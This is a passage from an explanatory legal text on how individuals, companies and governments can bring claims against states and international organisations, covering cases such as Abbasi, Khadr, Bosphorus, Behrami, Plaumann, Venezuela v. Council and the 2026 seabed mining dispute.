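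When the ICJ ordered Congo to pay Guinea US$95,000, it fixed an amount of damages for the first time since 1949. The money was owed to Guinea, although the judges noted that it was meant to repair Diallo's injury. Guinea litigated for over thirteen years on his behalf, which few people in his position can expect from their governments. Even so, the case did not cover the debts that seem to have led to his expulsion, because they were owed to his companies.

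### Governments that refuse

A person whose government will not act can ask a court at home to order it to do so. The constitutions of many states recognise some right to protection abroad. Courts in Britain, South Africa and Canada have reviewed governments' decisions in such cases, but have been reluctant to tell ministers what to demand of another country.

Feroz Abbasi, a British national captured in Afghanistan, was in American custody at Guantánamo Bay in 2002 and could not challenge his detention in court. His mother asked the English courts to make the Foreign Secretary take up his case. The Court of Appeal described his position as a "legal black hole" and thought his detention objectionable. It held that he could legitimately expect the government to consider his request, and that a judge could intervene if a refusal was irrational or ignored that expectation. But the judges would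 not dictate foreign policy, and they dismissed the claim because British officials were already in contact with the United States about the detainees.

*Kaunda* (2004) involved 69 South Africans whom Zimbabwe was holding on suspicion of plotting to overthrow the government of Equatorial Guinea. They feared that Zimbabwe would send them there to face the death penalty, and they asked South Africa's Constitutional Court to order their government to intervene. The court found no constitutional right to diplomatic protection, but it held that citizens may request it and that the government must consider the request properly. In a passage that the International Law Commission quotes, the court said that if the government refused to help in a clear case of gross abuse, "a court would order the government to take appropriate action". It did not think the case had reached that point and dismissed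 the application.

Omar Khadr's case went further because Canada had itself violated his rights. Khadr, a Canadian, was 15 when American forces captured him in Afghanistan in 2002. Canadian officials questioned him at Guantánamo and passed the results to the United States. By 2004 they knew his jailers had deprived him of sleep to make him less resistant. The lower courts ordered the government to ask for his return. In January 2010 the Supreme Court agreed that Canada had breached his constitutional rights and was still doing so, but it replaced the order with a declaration and left the government to decide how to respond. Khadr returned to Canada in September 2012.

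These courts reviewed how a government reached its decision, and the Canadian judges also condemned its officials' conduct. None of the three top-level rulings required a minister to make a particular demand of a foreign government. The judges were cautious because they could not know what else was at stake in a negotiation, or whether a public demand would make matters worse. For a detainee, however, a right to have her case properly considered is worth much less than a right to protection, and less still if her own government supports the measure against her.

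### Claims against an organisation

Article 1 of the 2006 Articles covers only claims against states, so a trader injured by an international enforcer needs another rule that lets her government claim against the organisation. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the responsibility of international organizations, with commentaries* (2011) contains one, although the Commission cautioned that these articles do not necessarily have the same authority as its earlier ones on states.

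Under Article 43, a state may complain as an injured party if the organisation broke an obligation it owed to that state individually. If the obligation was owed to a group of states or to the whole international community, the breach must have specially affected the complaining state or radically changed the position of everyone to whom it was owed. Article 45 adds two conditions. A state claiming for one of its nationals must satisfy the rules on nationality. When the rule on local remedies applies, the injured person must first have tried any available and effective remedy that the organisation provides. This can include an outside court or tribunal whose competence the organisation has accepted. Many organisations offer outsiders no such remedy, so this condition will often be easy to meet.

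The nationality rule does not apply when other states complain under Article 49 about a duty owed to the international community as a whole, but any rule on exhausting remedies still applies, according to the United Nations commentary. Article 50 preserves any right private parties may have to claim directly but does not create a new one.

Governments have made such claims successfully. UN peacekeepers in the Congo injured foreign residents and damaged their property in the early 1960s, and Belgium took up its nationals' complaints. In 1965 the UN agreed to pay Belgium a lump sum of US$1.5 million. No court had jurisdiction over the UN, so the settlement depended on negotiation and on Belgium's willingness to pursue their claims.

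If negotiation fails, a state may take countermeasures by temporarily not performing an obligation it owes the organisation. Article 51 allows this only to induce the organisation to comply with its duties, and the state must limit the effect on the organisation's work. Under Article 52, member states of the organisation must also respect its rules and first use any other appropriate means of inducing compliance. The World Health Organization observed that for members of near-universal bodies, such as those in the UN system, the rules could make the option "largely virtual". Almost every state belongs to the UN, so the traders' governments most likely to need countermeasures would have little scope to use them.

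### Claims by the million

Governments can also agree to set up a special body to deal with thousands of claims. After the hostage crisis in Tehran, the United States and Iran set up the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal in January 1981. Nationals of either country presented their own claims against the other government if the claims were for US$250,000 or more, and their own government presented smaller claims for them. Private parties filed about 1,000 large claims, and the two governments filed about 2,800 small ones.

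The threshold spared people with modest losses the cost of international arbitration, but it also gave them less control over their claims. In 1990 Iran paid US$105 million to settle the small American claims together with some claims of the US government. An American commission then decided how much each claimant should receive. Owners of large claims could keep arguing their own cases before the Tribunal. For dual nationals, the Tribunal asked which nationality was dominant and effective, a test close to the one in Article 7.

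The UN Compensation Commission was far larger. The Security Council created it in 1991 to assess losses from Iraq's invasion and occupation of Kuwait and pay for them out of Iraqi oil revenue. It received about 2.7 million claims seeking some US$352 billion. By early 2022 it had paid about US$52 billion on roughly 1.5 million successful claims.

Individuals could not file their own claims. Governments collected and submitted them in batches, which could include claims from foreign residents as well as nationals. A company could file directly if its government failed to file for it. The UN Development Programme, the UN refugee agency and the UN agency for Palestinian refugees filed for people whom no government would represent, many of them Palestinians. International organisations could claim for their own losses, and the International Law Commission lists six that received compensation,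 including the Arab Fund for Economic and Social Development.

The UN Compensation Commission also dealt with two weaknesses of ordinary diplomatic protection. It set deadlines for governments to distribute the money and limited what they could deduct for handling claims. It also let UN agencies file for people without an effective nationality, who still could not file for themselves. Agencies might do the same for people injured by an enforcer, if the agencies were independent of the enforcer and it had agreed to answer the claims. Iraq had no choice, because the Security Council imposed the scheme on it after a military defeat.

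## Complaints by individuals to human rights courts

Several human rights treaties allow people to file complaints themselves, whereas claimants at the UN Compensation Commission needed a government or a UN agency to file for them. An *individual petition* is a complaint that a person sends directly to an international body, and she may bring it against her own state.

The busiest body for such complaints is the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which applies the European Convention on Human Rights. All 46 members of the Council of Europe, which is much larger than the European Union, are parties to the Convention.

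### From application to judgment

Article 34 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows individuals, groups and non-governmental organisations to complain to the European Court of Human Rights, but only about a state party that they say has violated their rights under the Convention. For example, a trader living in Antwerp could complain about Belgium if the Belgian authorities froze the trader's account and the trader claimed that this violated a Convention right.

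According to the European Court of Human Rights' admissibility guide, a person may apply whatever her nationality, residence or legal capacity, if the alleged violation took place within the respondent state's jurisdiction. In diplomatic protection, by contrast, nationality matters. Children can apply, and so can adults under guardianship, even without the guardian's consent. In 2025 the Court accepted an application from an unregistered Russian political movement because it had a recognised leadership and common aims. Public authorities cannot apply. The Court has turned away municipalities and, in 2020, the Democratic Republic of Congo, which had tried to use the route for non-governmental organisations to sue Belgium.

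As in diplomatic protection, the trader must first exhaust domestic remedies, here in the Belgian courts. She then has four months from the final domestic decision to apply to the Court in Strasbourg, down from six before an amending treaty, Protocol No. 15, shortened the limit. In 2025 the Court's staff disposed of 8,300 files administratively, 93% of them because the application did not contain what the rules require, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Analysis of statistics 2025* (2026).

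A single judge, helped by rapporteurs from the Court's staff, rejects applications that are clearly inadmissible, and the applicant cannot appeal. Three judges did this until June 2010, when Protocol No. 14 gave the job to one because the Court was overwhelmed. An application can be rejected if, for example, the applicant missed the deadline, suffered no significant disadvantage, or made a "manifestly ill-founded" complaint, such as by failing to support it with evidence or merely asking the Court to act as a further court of appeal.

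Other applications go to a committee of three judges if settled case law covers them, and otherwise to a Chamber of seven. The Court sends the complaint to the government for a reply and usually examines admissibility and substance together. The parties may settle at this stage. A Grand Chamber of 17 judges hears a few of the most important cases. A final judgment binds the respondent state.

In 2025 the European Court of Human Rights allocated 31,800 new applications to judges, 10% more than in 2024. It decided 38,573 applications and declared inadmissible or struck out 31,562 of them (about 82%). Single judges made 27,488 of these decisions. The Court joins similar cases, so the remaining 7,011 applications led to 914 judgments. The Council of Europe's *The European Court of Human Rights publishes its annual report* counts 816 judgments that found a violation, so an applicant who receives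 a judgment usually wins. At the end of the year 53,450 applications were pending, more than a third of them against Türkiye.

The 82% figure somewhat overstates the share of applicants who got nothing. It includes 1,074 friendly settlements and 174 cases that the Court closed after the government made a formal declaration, normally admitting a breach and offering redress. But the Court found most of the applications in the 82% inadmissible (28,589).

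The European Court of Human Rights has not been overwhelmed by complaints from individuals, as some fear an international court open to them would be. In 2025, leaving Russia aside, it received 0.43 applications for every 10,000 of the roughly 700 million inhabitants of its member states. It copes with that number only because a single judge can dismiss a weak case quickly. The Court acknowledges in its guide that answering every hopeless application delays the cases that deserve attention.

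### Who counts as a victim

Complainants must have *victim status*, which means that the act they complain of affects them personally. The Court does not hear complaints filed in the public interest by people who are not themselves affected. In *Kovačević v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2025), a voter objected to ethnic and territorial rules that limited which candidates he could vote for. The Grand Chamber held that he was criticising the country's constitutional structure in general and was not a victim.

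The Antwerp trader is a direct victim because the freezing order applies to her own money. The Court decides for itself who is a victim, so a Belgian court's decision to let her sue does not settle the question in Strasbourg.

When someone has died or disappeared, close relatives can complain as indirect victims. The judges look at the actual relationship. In a 2025 case about a fugitive prisoner shot by French gendarmes, they accepted the stepmother who had raised him but not his half-brother's partner. In a 2026 Italian case, they accepted an uncle and a nephew but not cousins. They are stricter when the complaint has little to do with the death. In *Sanles Sanles v. Spain* (2000), a man's sister-in-law and heir could not pursue his claim to an assisted suicide because he could not pass on the right he had asserted.

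A potential victim can also complain, which matters when an authority acts in secret or has not yet carried out a threat. In *Klass* (1978) the Court let German applicants challenge a surveillance law although they could not show that anyone had monitored them. It now accepts such complaints from people whom a surveillance law covers if they have no domestic remedy. A foreigner facing removal to a country where he risks torture can complain before he is removed. In other cases, applicants need reasonable and convincing evidence that a violation is likely to affect them personally, and suspicion is not enough. In *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024) the Court set an even stricter test for individuals who complain about climate change.

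An association does not count as a victim just because its members are victims, even if it exists to defend them. The Court made an exception in 2014 for Valentin Câmpeanu, a young Romanian man with HIV and a severe learning disability who had died in a psychiatric hospital. He had no family to complain for him, so the judges let a legal charity do so, although he had never authorised it. Otherwise, the state could have escaped scrutiny because its victim had been so isolated.

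### The Americas, Africa and the United Nations

In the Inter-American system, as in the European system before 1998, individuals complain first to a commission. Under Article 44 of the American Convention on Human Rights, any person or group, or any non-governmental organisation that a member state legally recognises, may petition the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights in Washington. The petitioner need not be the victim. Under Article 61, only the Commission and states parties may refer a case to the Inter-American Court in San José. The victim cannot appeal to the Court if the Commission decides against referral, but if it does refer the case, she and her lawyers can present their own arguments and evidence.

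Most companies and other legal persons have no rights under the American Convention. The Court confirmed this in February 2016 in Advisory Opinion OC-22/16, requested by Panama. It relied on Article 1(2), which defines a person as a human being. It recognised Indigenous and tribal communities as holders of rights, because their members exercise some rights collectively. Trade unions can also complain about violations of certain union rights, under a separate protocol that not every state has joined. An owner or member of an organisation may still complain if a measure against the organisation violates her own rights.

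A charity can complain to the European Court of Human Rights as the victim of a measure against itself, but it can seldom complain for someone else. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights lets a charity file a petition for a stranger, though the charity generally cannot be a victim itself.

Individuals can bring complaints to the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights only against states that have made the Article 34(6) declaration, which Nigeria had not done when Falana sued. The complainant need not be personally affected, so access is wider than in Strasbourg for complaints against the few states with declarations. RFK Human Rights' *Tunisia Fact Sheet* (2025) counts seven active declarations and names Burkina Faso, The Gambia, Ghana, Guinea-Bissau, Malawi and Mali. Niger is the seventh. If no government has changed its position since then, individuals can sue seven of the African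 Union's 55 members.

According to the African Court Coalition, five other governments have withdrawn their declarations: Rwanda in 2016, Tanzania in 2019, Benin and Côte d'Ivoire in 2020, and Tunisia in a notice dated 3 March 2025. Tunisia's withdrawal took effect in March 2026, and the government gave no official reason, according to International IDEA's *Tunisia withdraws individuals' and NGOs' access to African Court* (2025). Rwanda withdrew days before a hearing in a case that the opposition politician Victoire Ingabire had brought against it. The Court held that a withdrawal takes effect after a year and does not end pending cases. It later ruled partly in Ingabire's favour.

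Tardzenyuy (2026), in *The folly of asking states to voluntarily submit to a higher power*, argues that the optional declaration is fundamentally flawed because it relies on governments to voluntarily expose themselves to complaints. The record supports him. Without a declaration, the African Commission and other states parties can still bring cases against a government, but a victim cannot make them do so. A European government, by contrast, has to leave the Convention altogether if it wants to end individual complaints. Even then, the Strasbourg court can rule on what the state did while it was a party. Russia ceased to be a party in September 2022, and the court still had about 7,200 applications against it at the end of 2025.

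The UN Human Rights Committee has the widest geographical reach. Its 18 independent experts monitor compliance with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and well over a hundred states have joined an optional protocol that lets individuals complain to it. Complainants must claim to be victims of a violation and first exhaust domestic remedies, and companies cannot complain. The Committee ends a case by issuing "views", which are not legally binding. It considers states obliged to take these views into account in good faith, and it asks them what they have done in response.

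A complainant who can go to either the European Court of Human Rights or the UN Committee has to choose carefully, because the Court refuses an application that is essentially the same as a case she has already taken to the Committee. She would usually do better at the Court, whose judgments bind the state.

### Complaints against organisations and their members

In all four systems the respondent must be a state. A person who wants to complain about an international enforcer can try to sue the organisation anyway, or can sue its member states.

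Complaints against the organisation itself have failed each time. In *Stephens v. Cyprus, Turkey and the United Nations* (2008), the applicant could not reach her house in the buffer zone that UN peacekeepers patrol in Cyprus. The European Court of Human Rights could not examine her complaint against the UN. The Council of Europe explains that international organisations are not parties to the Convention, so the Court can consider only whether member states are responsible.

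The African Court reasoned similarly in *Falana* (2012). Falana, a Nigerian lawyer, argued that he could sue the African Union as a corporate body representing its member states. The majority held that the Union was legally separate from its members and had not joined the protocol, so it could not be sued in their place. The three dissenting judges thought the clause requiring a declaration was invalid because it conflicted with the right of access to justice in the African Charter, the human rights treaty that the Court was set up to protect.

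It is difficult to sue an international organisation's member states over a decision in which they played no part. *Boivin v 34 Member States of the Council of Europe* (2008), decided by the European Court of Human Rights, arose from a staff dispute between Philip Boivin and Eurocontrol, which European governments created in 1960 to supervise air traffic. After the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal ruled on the dispute, Boivin complained to the Court, which saw his complaint as directed at that ruling. The Court found that belonging to the organisation did not make the states responsible, because they had not intervened in the dispute, directly or indirectly, and Boivin could identify no act or omission of their authorities that had harmed him.

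In *Gasparini v. Italy and Belgium* (2009), a case brought by a NATO employee, the Court accepted that states may be responsible in limited circumstances, when they transfer powers to an organisation whose internal system for resolving disputes is manifestly deficient. The employee complained that NATO's appeals board sat in private, but the judges did not think this serious enough. On this reasoning, member states could be more likely to be held responsible if an organisation has no complaints procedure than if it has a mediocre one. Governments therefore have a reason to provide at least a basic remedy when they create an enforcer.

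### When a state carries out the order

An applicant has a much better chance if a state's own officials carried out the organisation's decision. The leading case is *Bosphorus* (2005). A Turkish charter airline had leased two aircraft from Yugoslavia's national carrier. In 1993 Ireland impounded one of them at Dublin airport under a European Community regulation that implemented UN sanctions against Yugoslavia. The airline complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Ireland had violated its property rights.

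Ireland could not escape review by saying that the regulation had left it no choice. The Court held that a state is responsible for everything its organs do, including when they comply with international obligations. But it also wanted to leave governments room to cooperate, so it created the *Bosphorus presumption*. If an organisation protects fundamental rights in a way that is at least comparable to the Convention, though it need not be identical, the Court presumes that a state complied with the Convention when it did no more than the organisation required. The applicant can rebut the presumption by showing that the protection in her own case was manifestly deficient.

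The airline lost because the judges found the Community's protection equivalent and saw no manifest deficiency. In *Michaud v. France* (2012), however, the presumption did not apply, partly because the relevant European law had left France some discretion. An applicant first rebutted the presumption in *Bivolaru and Moldovan v. France* (2021), where France had surrendered a man to Romania under a European arrest warrant although its courts had solid evidence that he would be held in a badly overcrowded prison.

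For the Antwerp trader, the presumption makes winning harder without denying her a hearing. She has standing, and Belgium is a proper respondent.

### Behrami and Saramati

Two years after *Bosphorus*, the Court took a very different approach when the organisation was the UN itself. In March 2000 some boys in northern Kosovo found unexploded cluster bombs from NATO's air campaign. One bomb went off, killing Gadaf Behrami and badly injuring his brother Bekim. Their family sued France, blaming French soldiers in KFOR, the NATO-led force in Kosovo, for failing to mark or clear the site. Ruzhdi Saramati sued France and Norway, complaining that KFOR had detained him for months in 2001 and 2002 on the orders of its commanders, first a Norwegian officer and then a French one.

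The governments denied responsibility, arguing that their troops were acting for the UN. The UN told the Court that its civil administration in Kosovo, UNMIK, could not be blamed for the uncleared bombs because KFOR had not told it where they were.

In *Behrami and Saramati* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights first found that KFOR was in charge of detention and that UNMIK had taken over the supervision of mine clearance by October 1999 at the latest. Because UNMIK was part of the UN, the Court attributed UNMIK's failure to the UN.

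KFOR's actions were harder to attribute to the UN, because NATO commanded the force and states had volunteered the troops. The judges thought the key question was whether the Security Council had kept "ultimate authority and control" and delegated only operational command. They concluded that it had, because its resolution delegated the power expressly and in advance, limited the mandate, and required KFOR's leadership to report back. A permanent member could have vetoed an end to the mission, but the judges did not think this decisive. They therefore attributed Saramati's detention to the UN as well.

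A majority declared the complaints inadmissible. The UN was not a party to the Convention, and the judges refused to review states' acts that Security Council resolutions covered, because review would interfere with the UN's central task of keeping the peace. They applied this rule even to voluntary acts, such as contributing soldiers or voting for the resolution. They distinguished *Bosphorus* because in that case Irish officials had seized the aircraft in Ireland, on a minister's decision.

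The main criticism concerns attribution. Saramati and the Behramis had pointed out that KFOR soldiers answered to national commanders and followed national rules of engagement. Their own states paid and disciplined them, and only those states could prosecute them. An English court had already heard a claim over the conduct of British troops in KFOR. The judges replied that NATO's command had to be effective but not exclusive, and they saw no sign that any government had interfered in the detention.

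That reply makes it hard to see why the detention was the UN's act. Under the International Law Commission's rule on troops that a state lends to an organisation, attribution depends on who had effective control over the conduct. The Security Council had no say in whether KFOR detained Saramati. The Commission commented in 2011 that operational control seemed more significant than ultimate control, because ultimate control hardly implies any role in the act. The Commission's test might still not have helped Saramati, because if NATO had effective control, the detention was NATO's act, and NATO is not a party to the Convention either.

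A second weakness is that the Court treated the UN's responsibility as if it ruled out the states' responsibility. The Commission accepts that the same conduct can be attributed to more than one body. On that view, France could have been responsible for what its soldiers did even if the UN was too, and the judges would have had to examine France's role separately.

The governments defended the outcome largely by pointing to its consequences. France and Norway warned that states would hesitate to send peacekeepers if they might have to answer complaints in Strasbourg, and that overlapping national and regional standards could make missions unworkable. The United Kingdom thought it wrong in principle to impose a European human rights system on a force that the UN had set up. Germany argued that the Court had no power to review the UN's acts, and Denmark argued that any gaps in protection should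 be dealt with inside the UN.

These concerns are reasonable, particularly for a mission in which soldiers from many countries work under one command. But they support limiting the Court's role and do not show whose act the detention was. Denmark's answer also depends on the UN having an adequate remedy. The Court did not ask whether the UN had one, although it had considered the Community's protection of rights carefully in *Bosphorus*. As a result, it heard the substance of the complaint in *Bosphorus* but not of the complaints here, even though these complainants were less well protected.

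The Court has since narrowed the effect of *Behrami*. In *Al-Jedda v. the United Kingdom* (2011), British forces had interned a man in Iraq for more than three years. Britain relied on *Behrami*, but the judges found that the Security Council had neither effective control nor ultimate authority over the troops, and held Britain responsible. They also said they would presume that the Security Council does not intend states to violate human rights unless it clearly says so. The Court later reviewed Switzerland's enforcement of UN sanctions in *Nada* and *Al-Dulimi*. *Behrami* still applies to missions under a UN chain of command, but a government that enforces a UN measure at home can no longer expect the decision to prevent a hearing.

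### The European Union's accession

An organisation could become a proper respondent by joining the Convention, as the European Union has been trying to do. According to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, the Lisbon Treaty has obliged the EU to accede since December 2009, and the Convention has allowed it to since 2010. Negotiators agreed a draft in April 2013, but the EU's Court of Justice found it incompatible with the EU treaties in Opinion 2/13 of December 2014.

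Negotiators provisionally approved a revised agreement in March 2023 (ECHR Blog, 2025). Glas (2025), in *Friendly Settlements and Unilateral Declarations in Cases Involving EU law*, finds that the agreement deals with all of the Court of Justice's objections except one, which concerns foreign and security policy, where the EU's judges have only limited jurisdiction. The EU runs missions abroad under that policy, so the gap affects some of the people most likely to have a complaint against the EU as an enforcer.

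In 2026 the EU remains outside the Convention. The European Commission asked the Court of Justice for a new opinion on accession on 21 November 2025, according to *Between lights and shadows*. The request, Opinion 1/25, was before committees of the member states' ambassadors in February 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Opinion procedure before the Court of Justice (1/25)* (2026). The 2014 opinion took about 17 months, and at that pace the new one would come in spring 2027. Even if it is favourable, the EU's governments must agree unanimously, the European Parliament must consent, and all 46 existing parties must ratify. *EU Accession to the ECHR* adds that the EU has yet to clarify which of its institutions would take the decisions needed to make the agreement work.

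After accession, a person could sue the EU in Strasbourg over its own acts once she had exhausted the remedies in its courts. She would also be less likely to lose for naming the wrong respondent. The draft accession agreement lets the EU join a case against a member state as co-respondent, and a member state join one against the EU, so the judges can rule against both. The agreement covers only the EU, so a complaint against the UN would still fail, as one did in *Stephens*.

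## Companies as complainants

Until the EU joins the European Convention, a company with a complaint about the EU itself has to go to the EU's courts in Luxembourg. These are among the few courts where a firm can sue an international organisation directly. Firms that explore the deep seabed have a similar right against the body that regulates them. Most other companies must sue a state or persuade a government to act for them.

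### Direct and individual concern

Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU allows the EU's courts to annul unlawful acts of EU institutions. Member states and the main institutions can bring such an action without showing that the act affects them. Article 263(4) extends it to "any natural or legal person", which includes companies, but only in three situations:

- The act is addressed to the complainant, like a decision that fines a company for price-fixing.
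- The act is of "direct and individual concern" to the complainant, even if it is addressed to someone else.
- The act is a *regulatory act*, meaning a general rule adopted outside the EU's legislative procedure, and it concerns the complainant directly and needs no implementing measures.

The deadline is normally two months. An act is of direct concern if it changes the complainant's legal position by itself and leaves the authorities that apply it no real choice. Individual concern is much harder to show because of the test set in Plaumann v Commission.

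Plaumann & Co. imported fruit in Hamburg. In June 1961 the West German government asked the European Commission for permission to lower the duty on fresh clementines from outside the Community, according to *Opinion of Mr Roemer* (1963), the Advocate General's advice to the judges. Germany wanted to charge 10% instead of the full rate, which the interim order in *Plaumann v Commission EEC (Order)* gives as 13%. The Commission refused in May 1962, and Plaumann asked the Court of Justice to annul the refusal and award it about 39,000 marks.

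The Commission had addressed its refusal to Germany and argued that private parties could never contest a decision addressed to a state. The Court of Justice (1963) disagreed because the treaty referred to decisions addressed to "another person" without limiting the phrase, and the judges said they should not interpret rights to sue narrowly.

They then interpreted individual concern very restrictively, holding that a decision addressed to someone else concerns a complainant individually only if it affects him because of "certain attributes which are peculiar to" him or circumstances that distinguish him from everyone else. The refusal affected Plaumann as an importer of clementines, and anyone could start importing clementines at any time. The Court of Justice therefore declared the action for annulment inadmissible and did not examine whether the refusal was lawful. It dismissed the claim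 for compensation as unfounded.

The test depends on who could join the affected group later, not on how badly the measure hurts its present members. Plaumann would probably have lost even if it had been Germany's only clementine importer. In *Toepfer* (1965), grain dealers succeeded because a Commission decision affected only importers who had applied for a licence on 1 October 1963, a group nobody could join afterwards. People named in a measure also pass the test, so the Saudi businessman Yassin Abdullah Kadi could contest an EU regulation that froze his assets.

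The main objection to *Plaumann* is that the more people a measure harms, the less likely any of them is to be able to sue. Labus (2026) notes that the Court relied on the test to dismiss its two most prominent climate cases, *Carvalho* and *Sabo*. The *Carvalho* applicants included families who said that climate change threatened their livelihoods and that the EU's emissions targets were too weak. Because climate change affects everyone, the judges did not regard any of the applicants as individually concerned.

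Large companies also fail the test of individual concern. British American Tobacco firms sued over a 2022 directive that banned flavours in heated tobacco products. Because the directive required governments to change their national law, the firms could not use the rule for acts that need no implementing measures. The EU's General Court, which hears most private parties' cases at first instance, dismissed the action in September 2023 for lack of individual concern, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Nicoventures Trading Ltd. v. European Commission*. On appeal, *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou delivered on 12 June 2025* considered whether the Court of Justice should reconsider its case law. Four months later, a Dutch company that objected to a tax directive lost on the same ground in the Court of Justice's *Fugro NV v Council of the European Union* (2025).

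The usual defence of the test is that companies can sue in national courts instead. A national judge who doubts that an EU act is valid must refer the question to the Court of Justice. Two of the tobacco firms challenged the Irish regulations that put the directive into effect, and the Irish High Court referred their case. The Court of Justice upheld the directive, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *PJ Carroll and Nicoventures Trading v. Minister of Health*, so the firms got the ruling on the substance that they could not get by suing in Luxembourg. This route requires a national measure to contest and a judge willing to refer the question. Where an EU rule applies without any national measure, a company may have to break it and defend itself against the penalty, although companies have been able to challenge regulatory acts of this kind directly since 2009.

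### Venezuela v. Council

In November 2017 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, banned exports to Venezuela of equipment that the government there could use for repression or surveillance. Venezuela brought an action for annulment at the EU's court in Luxembourg in February 2018, because the ICJ could not hear a case against the EU. It sued under Article 263(4), the provision for private parties.

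The General Court declared the action inadmissible in September 2019 because the ban did not directly affect Venezuela's legal situation, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union. On appeal, the judges themselves raised the question of whether a foreign state is a "legal person". According to *European Court of Justice Allows Third Countries to Challenge EU Restrictive Measures*, Venezuela argued that nothing in the wording, purpose or context of Article 263(4) excluded it, while the Council argued that the term did not cover foreign states.

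In June 2021 the Court of Justice ruled that Venezuela was a legal person and had standing. According to EU Law Analysis (2021), the judges rejected the objection that the EU might have no equivalent right to sue in Venezuela, because the EU's duty to respect the rule of law did not depend on reciprocity. The ban concerned Venezuela directly because it stopped European suppliers from selling to the country. Venezuela did not have to pass the *Plaumann* test, since the ban was a regulatory act that needed no implementing measures.

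The Court of Justice sent the case back to the General Court, which dismissed Venezuela's claim on the merits in 2023. A foreign government targeted by EU sanctions can therefore sue the EU over them without the EU's consent to the particular case. It can use this route only against the EU, because the court's jurisdiction comes from the EU's treaties.

### Mining contractors and the seabed regulator

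The International Seabed Authority controls mining of the seabed beyond any state's jurisdiction. Companies explore there under contracts with the Authority, which can penalise them, end a contract or refuse to extend it. Under Article 187 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a contractor can bring a case against the Authority before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea.

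Article 187(c) covers disputes over the contract itself and over acts or omissions that relate to activities in the Area and either are directed at the other party or directly affect its legitimate interests. To get a contract, a company needs sponsorship from a state party to the convention. The claim belongs to the company, whereas in diplomatic protection it would belong to the state, but the sponsor may take part in the proceedings. Article 187 also admits some applicants to whom the Authority has refused a contract, and it lets states parties sue the Authority for breaching the convention.

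The convention entered into force in 1994, but nobody sued the Authority under Article 187 until June 2026. The complainants were Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. (TOML), subsidiaries of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) explains that the United States had ordered its agencies in April 2025 to facilitate seabed mining under American law, including in the Area. The Metals Company then announced that it would pursue commercial mining through its American subsidiary.

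In July 2025 the Authority's Council of 36 elected member states ordered an inquiry into whether contractors were complying with their contracts. A spokesperson for The Metals Company told RNZ (2025) that its subsidiaries were in full compliance. All 21 contractors gave the Authority similar assurances, but its Legal and Technical Commission questioned two of them further. In March 2026 the Commission asked NORI whether it had done or planned anything that might help someone appropriate part of the Area outside the convention, and whether it had shared exploration data. NORI asked about the procedure and the legal basis for the questions. The Commission's chair replied that she could not take a position before her colleagues next met, and NORI sued.

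NORI complained only that the Authority had not told it the basis of the inquiry or given it a proper chance to respond. It did not ask the judges to decide whether it had broken its contract. The Authority objected that the case was premature because it had only asked questions. It also relied on Article 189, which bars the Chamber from reviewing the Authority's discretionary powers or declaring its rules invalid.

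In its interim order of 18 July in *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026), the ITLOS Chamber found that it appeared to have jurisdiction. It reasoned that the Authority could choose whether to investigate but had to respect due process, and that money could not always make up for a lost opportunity to take part in a decision. The Chamber unanimously ordered the Authority to follow due process and to give NORI enough information to answer the questions. It issued a parallel order for TOML.

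NORI asked the Chamber to suspend the inquiry, but the Chamber did not. Hong (2026), in *Before Exploitation Begins*, reads the orders as preserving the Authority's supervisory role while imposing procedural safeguards. The Council later extended a disputed exploration contract, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. The contract was apparently NORI's, which was due to expire on 22 July.

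The judges found NORI's right to due process plausible and noted that the Authority did not contest its existence, but they left open whether the Authority had violated that right and whether the Chamber had jurisdiction over the merits. The Metals Company's chief executive, Gerard Barron, slightly overstated these findings when he said the Chamber had "confirmed" that these protections were legal rights (TMC (2026)).

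Even so, the orders make the route more useful than its wording suggested. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026) points out that contractors can challenge the Authority's conduct during an investigation, without waiting for its final decision. In the EU courts in Luxembourg, by contrast, a company usually cannot contest a preparatory step.

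### Arbitration against states

Investor–state arbitration lets companies bring claims directly before an international tribunal, but almost always against a state. In thousands of investment treaties, governments have promised to treat each other's investors fairly and not to take their property without compensation. In many of these treaties, they also consent in advance to arbitration, so a foreign investor who believes the host state has broken such a promise can start a case without asking its own government. The investor and the state usually appoint one arbitrator each, and a third presides.

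A company suing a state under an investment treaty must have the nationality of the other treaty state and an investment that the treaty covers. Most treaties do not require it to exhaust local remedies first. They often protect shareholders too, so investors like those in *Barcelona Traction* could now bring their own claims if a treaty applied.

A company can also, within limits, gain access to arbitration by changing its ownership structure. Australia announced in April 2010 that it would require plain packaging for cigarettes. In February 2011 Philip Morris transferred its Australian business to a Hong Kong subsidiary, which then sued under a treaty between Hong Kong and Australia. In 2015 the arbitrators refused to hear the claim because the company had restructured to bring a case over a dispute it could already foresee.

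A company that loses business because a state has carried out an international enforcer's order could try bringing an investment treaty claim against that state. It usually cannot bring one against the enforcer, because international organisations have rarely joined investment treaties. The EU was an exception when it joined the Energy Charter Treaty, and in 2019 the company behind the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline began arbitration against the EU under that treaty. The EU left the treaty in 2025.

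### Kodak and Fuji

Only members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which are governments and the EU, can bring disputes there, even though its rules protect trade that companies carry on. A company that loses a market has to persuade its government to complain.

In May 1995 the American film manufacturer Kodak petitioned the US Trade Representative, the government's trade negotiator, to act against Japan under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which let companies file such requests. Kodak claimed that Japanese policies had helped its rival Fuji dominate the distribution of photographic film and keep foreign brands out of shops. Kodak and Fuji both hired lawyers and published long accounts of the Japanese market. In June 1996 the United States brought a case against Japan at the WTO.

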